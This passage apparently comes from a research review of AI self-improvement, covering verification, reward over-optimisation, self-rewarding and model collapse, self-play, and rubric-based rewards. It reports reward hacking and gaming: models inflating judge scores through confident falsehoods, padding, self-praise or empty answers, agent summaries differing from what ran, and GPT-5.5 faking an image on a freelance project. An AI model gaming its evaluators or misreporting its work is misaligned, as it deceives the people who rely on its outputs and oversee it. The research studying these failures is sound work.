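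Even a flawless checker certifies only the formal proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found that the Lean version didn't correspond to the written argument. This mismatch doesn't invalidate the Lean proof, but it means that passing the check is little evidence that the written explanation is sound. People can also be certain that a result is true before they fully understand why. Two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Rubinstein's 265-page guide to it still relied on thirteen statements without proving them outright.

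Formal proof is becoming easier to use. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with access to a leading AI model verify their own papers. AI developers can use the same methods to prove that a faster algorithm always gives the same answer as a slower one. But many of their questions are about what will happen in practice, such as whether a new mix of data will produce a more useful model. To answer those, they have to train the model and measure the result.

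### When a learned score stops tracking quality

Developers often use people's ratings to train a model to judge answers, then train another model to score well with that judge. The judge can rate far more answers than people have time to read, but it has learned only an approximation of what they value.

Suppose people tend to rate accurate, confident answers highly, so the judge rewards both accuracy and confidence. At first, the model raises its score mainly by making fewer mistakes. Once accuracy becomes hard to improve further, sounding more confident becomes the easier way to raise the score. Eventually the model states doubtful claims as facts, which makes its answers worse even as its score keeps rising.

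Reward over-optimisation occurs when a model optimises a learned score so far that true quality falls. Chen and colleagues credit the classic measurements to Gao and colleagues, who found that true quality rises, peaks and then falls as the model optimises the score. A developer who watches only the score can't see where the peak is.

More recent work shows that a second judge may not reveal the problem. In a self-play study by Zhou, which Chen, Zhu and Zheng discuss, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while their accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted some of the same wrong answers. In Chen, Zhu and Zheng's formula, the second judge overstates the gain by the increase in the first judge's bias multiplied by the share of that bias the two have in common. If training has inflated the first judge's scores by four points and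 the second judge shares half the bias, the second judge will overstate the improvement by two points.

To measure that shared bias, developers need a reference with unrelated errors, such as a program they can run, a fixed set of correct answers or a panel of experts whose agreement they have measured. A reference is even more important when a system changes its evaluator as it goes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 such systems among 90 studies, eight of which reported no fixed outside reference. Researchers are using self-improvement loops to make judges better, but Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this corrects or worsens the judges' biases.

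### How published systems check their results

Most published systems avoid these difficulties by working on tasks that are easy to check. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 recent systems and found that 69% improved against something a machine could check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical target. Nearly all the systems tested on science were in this group, because they answered multiple-choice or other questions with known answers. In real research, someone has to choose the question, and the answer isn't known yet.

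Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined whether researchers test the improvement process or only its final product. They searched for papers that used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant, and found 90 that applied it to their own systems. A higher final score can show that a system got better, but not that the process would work a second time or that the system became better at improving itself.

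| What the researchers tested | Studies that did so |
|---|---|
| The final system on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| The results of at least two complete runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Earlier and later improvers from the same start, with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claimed a better improver (15%) |

The first two figures are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the initial classification, and a person independently classified a random sample. When the two disagreed, a third reader agreed with the person in 174 of 177 cases. In the corrected sample, 45% of the studies used tasks that had played no part in selection, and 14% tested repeated runs. These percentages are imprecise because the sample contained 22 of the 90 studies.

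The comparison in the last row of the table matters most for recursive self-improvement. During an ordinary run, the system and the procedure that improves it change together. If the later procedure produces bigger gains, it may be better, or the system may have become easier to improve. To separate these explanations, researchers have to give the old and new procedures identical copies of the system and the same budget.

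Tan and colleagues made this comparison with a 35-billion-parameter model. After one round of improvement, they made two copies of the improved model. The original procedure raised one copy's average score across four benchmarks by 4.9 points, while a procedure the system had revised raised the other's by 7.2. This is good evidence that the system had become better at improving itself, at least on coding, mathematics and science questions that a machine could mark.

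### Does improvement track the quality of the check?

Chen and colleagues say that self-improvement has been strongest where evaluators are most reliable. They describe this as a qualitative pattern in the papers they surveyed, "not a measured law". The worked example gives one reason to expect the pattern, since a loop with fewer false passes keeps more of its gains, but there are other possible explanations.

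Tan and colleagues ranked 22 fields by how hard their results are to check. Their five-step scale runs from automatic tests, through simulation, reproducing published results and laboratory experiments, to work that only experts can judge. They then counted the self-improvement loops that researchers had built in each field. Of the 55 loops, 53 were in the three easiest groups to check. The rank correlation between difficulty of checking and number of loops was −0.75, where −1 would mean that every step towards harder checking went with fewer loops.

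Tan and colleagues tested whether this pattern arises simply because models are better at easily checked subjects, using the 17 fields for which they had a measure of model ability. Fields that were harder to check still had fewer loops after the researchers controlled for ability (−0.67). Ability predicted the number of loops less strongly after they controlled for difficulty of checking (0.45, not statistically significant). With only 17 fields, though, ability could still have a substantial effect. Models perform fairly well in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy, but researchers have built almost no loops in those fields.

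The count also reflects where researchers chose to work rather than how much their systems improved. They have good reasons to choose fields with automatic tests, where experiments are inexpensive and success is easy to demonstrate. In a field without a reliable evaluator, a system could improve a lot without anyone being able to prove it. Coding also has plentiful training data and commercial demand, which could speed up progress regardless of how good the tests are.

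Models can sometimes improve without an external check. Chen and colleagues cite a method that improved a model's programming by training it on its own output, without running tests or using another model as a teacher. Even with a reliable check, gains can shrink. Tan and colleagues had six leading models improve the instructions and tools they worked with, using a benchmark of computer tasks with automatic tests. The models gained an average of 7.3 points in the first round, 2.8 in the second and 1.2 in the third. By then their average score was 91.3%, so the benchmark left little room for further improvement.

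A direct test would run the same loop on the same task with the same model and budget, and vary only the error rate of the check. Comparing published systems can't replace this test, because they use different tasks, measures and budgets. The evidence supports the claim that researchers build loops where results are easy to check, but it gives weaker support to the claim that each increase in the check's reliability brings more improvement.

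### When checking is slow or expensive

An accurate check can still slow a self-improvement loop if it takes too long. In the worked example, the loop with the strict check improved by 49% after 1,000 proposals. At one minute per check, those proposals would take about 17 hours. A laboratory that could run 50 experiments a month would need 20 months, improving by only about 2% a month. Tan and colleagues argue that such a laboratory would benefit more from help in choosing its 50 experiments than from a system that proposed 5,000.

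A quick check can help with that choice, even if it is too unreliable to use alone. Suppose the laboratory first applies the lax check, which passes 140 of the 1,000 proposals, and runs experiments only on those. It would finish in less than three months and still improve by about 49%, provided the two checks' errors are unrelated. If both tend to miss the same faults, the experiments will remove fewer false gains.

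AI developers do something similar when they try an idea on a small model before paying to train a large one. A real gain on the small model may disappear on the large one, as may have happened when Anthropic tried its agents' method on Claude Sonnet 4. Testing more ideas on small models wouldn't reveal this, so developers have to test some on large models to learn how far they can trust the small-model results.

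Computer-checked proofs may also require a lot of computation to verify as they grow. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of rechecking proofs with independent programs can't handle projects of that size, so Lean's developers are working on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

Some checks also use up or damage what they test. A program can undo a failed change by restoring a saved copy, but a failed experiment may consume a rare sample or break a robot. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend starting with simulations, then running simpler physical tests, and requiring a person's approval before any step that can't be undone.

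## What happens when a model learns from its own judgement?

A model's judgement of its own answers is the easiest evaluation to obtain in the verification hierarchy and the least reliable. Experiments since 2023 show that a model can improve by learning from its own judgement, but the gains usually run out, and further training can leave the model worse than before. Loops that keep working usually have some grounding, meaning corrective information from outside the model, such as test results, measurements or human labels.

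### Asking a model to check its answer

The simplest kind of self-judgement needs no training. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about one percentage point on GSM8K, but its accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

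Other researchers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that those researchers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K.

When a model is already accurate, reviewing its answers can fix only a few but could spoil many. When 95 of 100 answers are right, a review that fixes all five mistakes still lowers accuracy if it spoils more than five correct answers. The model therefore has to be very good at recognising when to leave an answer alone.

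Later work has qualified this result. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) reports that reviewing helps if the prompt is neutral and the model answers without randomness. But the evidence came mainly from one set of common-sense questions, and when Huang and colleagues had tested Llama-2 under the same conditions, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Better evidence comes from *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), in which models recovered from errors that researchers had inserted into their reasoning. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to judge its own answers improved both its judgements and its answers, but an outside verifier supplied the labels for that training.

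### The Mirror Loop study

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested what happens when a model repeatedly reviews its own work. The study ran 144 ten-round sequences on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. In each round, the model received its previous answer and an instruction to improve it without adding new information. Some sequences also included one outside check, such as a calculation or fact check, in the third round.

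DeVilling measured how much the text changed between rounds, on a scale where 0 means that two versions are identical. Without an outside check, the average change fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. The fall ranged from 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 84% for Claude 3 Haiku. As the changes shrank, accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly. The models were mostly rewording what they had already written rather than settling on correct answers.

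In the sequences with an outside check, the amount of change rebounded by 28%, from 0.148 in the second round to 0.190 in the fourth. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a return to progress, but they measured how much the text changed, not whether the answers improved. A model that has just received a new fact will naturally revise more. The stronger finding is that ten rounds of self-criticism without new information did not make the answers more accurate.

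### How a model comes to reward its mistakes

A model's answers contain some information about which of them is right. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each GSM8K question nine times and took the most common answer, accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 76.7% for a single attempt. Self-rewarding training is meant to build this kind of gain into the model. The model generates answers and also supplies the reward, often by treating the majority answer as correct.

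Suppose a model answers a question 16 times. Ten attempts give 12, four give 15 and two give other numbers. If the correct answer is 15, majority voting still scores each 12 as 1 and every other answer as 0. After the training software subtracts the average score, each 12 has +0.375 and each 15 has −0.625. Training then makes 12 more likely, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. The loop is self-confirming because the model makes the same mistake when judging answers as it made when giving them.

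In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on arithmetic and deliberately added errors to its rewards. At the same overall error rate, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Self-rewarding methods drift towards rewarding wrong answers, because their largest reward errors occur when the model is confidently wrong. Combining votes from several different models reduced the problem, beating the best single-model method by 6.2% and coming within 3.6% of training with known answers. Voting helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

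The mathematics shows why more self-rewarding can't correct a wrong majority. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive the best possible update when the majority answer has share p:

new share = p × k ÷ (p × k + 1 − p)

Here k is greater than 1, and it is larger when the training rules let the model change more in one step. If k is 2, a 60% share grows to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. Real updates move the share only part of the way to the formula's value, but He and colleagues prove that it still approaches 100%, as long as each update raises it and the majority answer stays the same.

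He and colleagues saw this when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting worked at least as well as training with the correct answers. Then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Almost every setting they tried eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps. Some other confidence-based rewards failed differently, producing answers that were too short or full of repeated text.

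Among 25 problems examined more closely, training changed whether the model's preferred answer was right in only three. In the other 22, the model just became more confident. But training on problems that the model mostly got wrong still led it to solve two problems it had not trained on. Self-rewarding can therefore bring out ability that a model already has, which explains the early gains, but it provides no signal for when to stop training.

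### How rare cases disappear

A different problem arises when one model's output becomes the next model's training data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, 2024). Successive models first lose rare cases and later produce output that bears little resemblance to the original data.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000 documents, 900 cover common subjects and the other 100 each cover a different rare subject. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents, which become the only training data for the next model. Each rare subject has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of being missing from the new documents. The next model has no training data on a missing subject, so it can't write about it, and the loss is permanent. Rare subjects that remain face a similar risk in the next generation.

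The table shows how many of the 100 rare subjects would remain on average, and what would happen if 10% of each new collection were fresh human documents.

| Generation | No human documents | 10% fresh human documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 | 50 |
| 5 | 27 | 38 |
| 10 | 16 | 34 |
| 50 | 4 | 33 |

The collection can look healthy while this happens. In the tenth generation, rare subjects still account for about 100 of the 1,000 documents on average, but those documents cover only 16 subjects. Real models also make learning errors, so they lose some cases and produce others that were never in the data.

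Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a 125-million-parameter language model on text produced by the previous one. Later generations became worse at predicting real text when their training data included none of the original Wikipedia text, but the decline was minor when 10% of the original text was kept. The two tests used different amounts of training, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

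Self-improving systems can also lose variety in the exercises they write for themselves. A model might still know geometry but stop setting itself geometry problems because algebra earns more reward. This narrowing leaves the model with nothing new to practise, which is a different problem from model collapse, where the model loses knowledge. Adding old text to the training data may prevent collapse without making the exercises more varied.

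### Real data, filters and outside rewards

Developers rarely have to discard all their human data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes several studies in which adding generated data to a growing collection, instead of replacing the real data, reduced collapse. In the example above, the original document on each rare subject would remain available. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that complete replacement leads to collapse, but finds that even 1% real data changes the outcome. In the example, 1% would keep only about eight rare subjects in the collection at any one time, but missing subjects could return.

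A large share of real data doesn't always prevent collapse, though. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) cites an image model that collapsed after repeated retraining on its own pictures of faces, even when these made up just 3% of its training data.

Developers can also filter generated data or reward only the answers that pass an outside test. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), each of the usual remedies requires the developer to control the training loop, know which model generated the data or have correct labels. Someone collecting text from the internet may have none of these. Outside tests alone also don't make training stable. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lin in which a model trained on real pass-or-fail results for code improved and then collapsed in the same run.

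### Self-play without human tasks

In self-play, a model writes its own exercises and learns by solving them. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without any human-written exercises. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out a missing output, input or program, and Python checks its answer. The model gets no reward for writing exercises that it always or never solves. Among the rest, harder exercises get a higher reward, so one that it solves in one of eight attempts gets 0.875.

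This practice raised the average mathematics score by 10.9 points for a general seven-billion-parameter model and by 15.2 points for a coding model, although all the exercises involved code. The "zero" in the name refers only to the exercises. Python still rejects broken programs and determines every correct answer, and the starting model had already learned from human text.

R-Zero is a similar system that doesn't use Python. One copy of the model generates questions and another generates several answers to each, with the most common answer counted as correct. The first copy gets the highest reward when about half the answers match the most common one. R-Zero's only outside guidance during training is a set of human-written rules, such as a penalty for repeating questions, so it is a much better test of whether a model can improve from its own judgement.

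*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that R-Zero improves but soon plateaus. The paper introduces R-Few, a version that also learns from a small sample of human-written questions and answers. The table compares average scores on nine mathematics and reasoning benchmarks for systems that all started from the same eight-billion-parameter model. SPICE, another self-play system, writes questions from existing documents and takes the answers from them.

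| Training | Outside signal | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | Only rules written by people | 53.7 |
| SPICE | A large collection of documents | 55.4 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 human examples | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 human examples | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 human examples | 56.0 |

Yu and colleagues took the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from another paper, so small differences may not mean much. R-Few also chose its exercises differently from R-Zero, which could explain part of its advantage. It still matched a model trained on 20 times as many human examples. Absolute Zero had a more reliable evaluator than R-Zero but scored slightly lower. Grounding may also need to be relevant, since Absolute Zero practised only on code while the benchmarks tested other subjects.

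Where the grounding enters the loop also matters. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the output of programs it had written itself. A filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if the outputs matched. With the filter, accuracy rose from 14% to 71% when Python scored the answers, and to 67% when the model scored them by majority agreement. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% in both cases, because the model had begun to write programs whose output varied between runs, so even Python couldn't score the answers properly.

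The model's own judgement was almost as useful as Python's, provided that Python had already removed the bad exercises. Pu and colleagues then let some faulty programs through the filter. When 20% got through, accuracy was still 65%, but at 40% it was close to zero. A broader average across several tests still looked normal at 40%, which could have hidden the failure. The exact threshold is uncertain, because letting 5% through from the start did almost no harm, but starting to do so after 150 training steps reduced final accuracy from 69% to 48%.

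Even with the strict filter, the loop ran short of useful exercises. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the model's proposals were usable. Letting faulty programs through the filter didn't help. Pu and colleagues suggest periodically adding new exercises from outside.

### Can self-distillation work without a verifier?

In self-distillation, a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has extra information. The copy might see a worked solution or, as *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes, the error messages from a failed program. This requires no separate reward, but the solution or error message is itself an outside signal. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) repeated two leading methods and found weaker gains than the original reports implied. Showing the copy a correct solution barely changed its output.

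*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) is a more serious counterexample. Lee and Liang gave Qwen3 models questions without answers. The models wrote several solutions, used prompts to check them and then trained on the ones that passed. No person, program or stronger model marked the work, yet the models improved on new questions in mathematics, science and code.

This result disproves the strict claim that a model can't improve without outside feedback. The models could probably recognise good solutions more reliably than they could write them, so training on the selected solutions narrowed the gap. But the questions came from outside, and Qwen3's developers had already trained it on problems with known answers, which may have given it some of its judgement. The method could stop working once the models write solutions as well as they can judge them. Gains that continued over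 many rounds without new questions or outside corrections would be much stronger evidence against the need for grounding.

### How much grounding is enough?

Nobody knows how much grounding a self-improvement loop needs. Chen and colleagues call this the "exchange rate of grounding" and list it first among their open problems. Existing experiments can't answer the question because they measure different things, such as the share of human text, the number of human-written questions or the proportion of faulty exercises that pass a filter. A little information can also have a large effect, as when A-Evolve-Training detected from a few leaderboard scores that its own measure was misleading.

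Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculate a ratio of human to generated data that guarantees stability. The ratio rises steeply as the rarest cases become rarer. For a model that learns perfectly and generates data in the proportions it has learned, their formula gives a ratio of more than two million human examples to each generated one if the rarest case makes up one in 1,000 examples. But their equations also imply that, in this ideal case, any steady supply of human data would eventually bring the model back to the original distribution. The formula gives a sufficient amount of human data, which can be far more than necessary. Zenil's theorem doesn't give a minimum either, because it concerns loops whose share of outside information shrinks towards zero.

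The answer probably also depends on what the loop is for. Occasional training on the original data may be enough to preserve what a model already knows. But a system that tries to build a better successor also needs new measurements to learn which ideas work, however good its judgement has become.

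## Can AI improve at work that has no automatic test?

Much of the work of building AI has no test that could give an improvement loop outside corrections. No program can determine whether a research plan is sensible, an explanation is clear or a new evaluation is fair. Developers can build a substitute, usually a second model that scores the work. They can also train a model on code and mathematics and hope the skills carry over.

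### From a task to a reward

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer should do, each with a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 items for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using a reference answer as a guide. The models labelled each item as essential (worth 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9). A separate model, the judge, then decides which items an answer meets. In the simplest version:

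reward = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

Suppose an agent has to report whether a new mix of training data made a small model better at mathematics. It writes a short, careful report and a long, padded one. The table shows how a judge might score the two reports against a five-item rubric.

| Item | Weight | Careful report | Padded report, lenient judge | Padded report, strict judge |
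|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the change in score on a fresh test | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the change with the variation between repeated runs | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says whether anything else that changed could explain the result | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Suggests a follow-up experiment | 0.3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids claiming more than the results support | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
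| **Reward** | | **0.74** | **1.00** | **0.33** |

The padded report mentions random variation without measuring it and lists other changes without saying whether they matter. It calls the new mix a breakthrough, then adds a stock sentence about caution. Training with a lenient judge, which gives this report full marks for mentioning the right topics, makes the style more likely, while a strict judge would reward the careful report.

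Rubrics can still work considerably better than a single mark. Gunjal and colleagues tested this on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. A model trained on a judge's marks out of ten scored 23.9%, and giving the judge a reference answer, without a rubric, raised this to 31.7%. Training with model-written rubrics gave 35.9% when the rubrics were based on reference answers, but only 32.0% when they were not. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. Expert knowledge in the reference answers therefore mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the rubric.

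HealthBench grades answers with rubrics, so it could reward the same flaws as the training. Rubric training also raised scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms, which is better evidence of real learning.

### How models game rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a model's progress comes from exploiting errors by the AI judge that scores its answers. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with either a weak or a strong judge, and had a panel of three leading models mark the same answers. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

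The difference grew during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the items the model had just started to get credit for. With the weak judge, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor predictor of its error rate after training, because training rewards whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

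Both judges made the same three kinds of mistake. They accepted half of a two-part requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or matched the general topic instead of the specific claim. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the wrong credits.

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel used the rubrics to compare its answers with the original model's, and preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, and less than 9% to penalties for errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author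 can list the facts an answer should contain, but not every way it might go wrong. In the worked example, the agent would lose no points for adding three pages of inaccurate background.

The panel is made up of models, so it may be wrong too. But model judges usually favour longer answers, so their preference for the original model's shorter ones is harder to dismiss.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They showed the model the rubric, collected its answers, and measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end. Developers could use this likelihood to decide when to stop training.

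Other fixes change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. It also describes another method, which drops random items at each step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. Automatic checks also help where they exist. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a system that did better with both checks and rubrics than with either alone.

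### Biases in the judge

A separate judge need not share the mistakes of the model it marks, but it has its own biases. Their effects are hard to isolate because several occur together and nobody knows an answer's true quality. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) introduced one bias at a time by adding a fixed bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise.

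A small model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training with the ordinary judge raised its score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. On a separate set of instructions, the model began to exploit a preference for certain words after 116 training steps and a preference for self-praise after 478. Exploitation began sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training on real quality also made that feature more common. Two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset produced no exploitation.

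These figures show that a single consistent preference can turn a useful training signal into a harmful one. They don't measure how much harm the biases of ordinary judges do, because the researchers chose the size of the bonus.

### Scoring each step

When a task has many steps, one score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. A step-level reward model, also called a process reward model, scores each step. Some versions use the lowest score as the reward, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low reward, while others use the score after the last step.

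In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, using only scores from reward models. Its rewards rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it solved fewer than 4% of the problems. The researchers attribute about 43% of the increase in reward to style. With one reward model, the trained model wrote elaborate but faulty reasoning. With another, it wrote so little that there was almost nothing to mark wrong. The problems were probably too hard for so small a model, but a sound evaluator would have given it low scores.

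In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), some models learned to give empty or meaningless answers. Others put a whole solution into one long step, which defeats the purpose of marking steps separately.

AI research offers a better way to check steps, because computers record much of what an agent does. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's summary can differ from what ran, so a judge that reads only the summary may reward work that never happened. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's intermediate results with recorded evidence. This check can catch experiments that were never run, but it can't determine whether an experiment was worth running.

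### Evaluators that learn with the model

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as a model improves, because more of the model's answers meet every item. Co-evolution tries to avoid this by training the evaluator alongside the model it scores. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used one eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions and write the rubrics for them. A much smaller judge, which never changed, applied the rubrics. Training alternated every 50 steps between improving the answers and improving the rubrics. A rubric earned a higher reward if it helped the judge tell the better answer in a pair from the worse one. The system created these pairs itself, partly by assuming that the model's recent answers were better than its older ones.

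The resulting model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7% when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. Training with a conventional reward model produced the weakest model, at 59.7%, even though that reward model had done very well on tests of judging. An evaluator that ranks existing answers accurately can evidently be a poor guide for training a model to produce new ones.

Most of the twelve benchmarks have known answers, so they provide little evidence about work that doesn't. On open-ended health and research questions, the learned rubrics agreed with experts' rubrics in 58% to 59% of comparisons between two answers. GPT-4.1's rubrics agreed in 51% to 53%, and guessing would give about 50%. The assumption that newer answers are better is also risky, because if a model drifts towards longer, emptier answers, its rubrics could end up rewarding them.

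Co-evolution can also stall. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, repeated the method and sampled several answers to each prompt. By step 1,000, all the answers received the same score on 44% of prompts, up from 29% at step 800, so the model learned nothing from those prompts. Its average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000. The researchers then built a system that checks whether answers with the same score really are alike, and retrains the rubric only if they differ. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule on all eight tasks they tried.

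The evaluator also needs current examples. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), an evaluator that kept training on the model's old answers sometimes got worse, while training the evaluator on the latest answers improved the model on all four writing benchmarks.

### Formal statements and later outcomes

A model can check some informal claims by translating them into a formal language such as Lean and trying to prove them, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the original wording was. The weak point is the translation, which by Xena's estimate missed the main theorem in about 13% of the OpenAI results with Lean code. Proofs also can't settle predictions, such as whether a new data mix will help a larger model.

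Researchers can score a prediction like that once they know the result. Suppose a model gives an experiment an 80% chance of success. One common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the model's penalty is 0.04 if the experiment succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Over many forecasts, models get the lowest average penalty when they are well informed and their stated probabilities accurately reflect their uncertainty.

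Real-world results may arrive too slowly to train on. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a drug that needs years of clinical trials. The model also gets no feedback on ideas that people rejected without testing them. Using old cases with known outcomes avoids the wait, but the model may have already read about those outcomes during training.

### Does practice on code and mathematics carry over?

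Developers would need fewer substitute tests if skills learned on checkable tasks improved other work. Comparisons between existing models can't show whether they do, because the models differ in both the questions they trained on and how their answers were scored. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied these two factors separately. They trained copies of a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions each. Some copies learned from answers that a computer could check, and others from the scores of a reward model trained on people's preferences.

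| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with known answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects with known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Open-ended chat with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics training improved scores on two conversation benchmarks, but only by about 45% as much as chat training did on one and 71% as much on the other. More training of the same kind doesn't seem to close the gap, since a model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

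Skills carried over better from chat to mathematics than from mathematics to chat. The model trained on chat, whose reward model was never given a correct answer, did about as well in mathematics and coding as the one trained on mathematics. The reward model may have learned to recognise some correct reasoning from people's preferences.

Other models judged the conversations, which could have favoured the chat-trained model, but its lead on Arena-Hard remained after an adjustment for length and formatting. A more serious limitation is that the starting model could barely hold a conversation. Some of the improvement from mathematics training may have come from learning to give a clear answer, which leading models can already do.

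### Freelance projects and medical diagnosis

The leading models have also improved quickly at paid work outside coding. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The projects are worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work.

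In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the figure was 15.8% by mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Anthropic also reported about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

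The index shows that agents got much better at work that has no automatic test, but not why. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety was giving them better tools for using a computer, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised their work, which may explain some of the improvement. Better coding could also have helped directly, since agents can operate much design software by writing scripts. Improvement of that kind wouldn't show that training on code had improved the agents' taste in design.

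The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent. It tuned this judge to match people's verdicts on older models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that didn't match its 3D model. A judge can catch this only by opening and inspecting the design file, which is the kind of work agents still do badly. But the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, and the Center found that criticism from another agent improved the finished work. An evaluator can therefore be useful for finding faults even when it accepts far too many projects.

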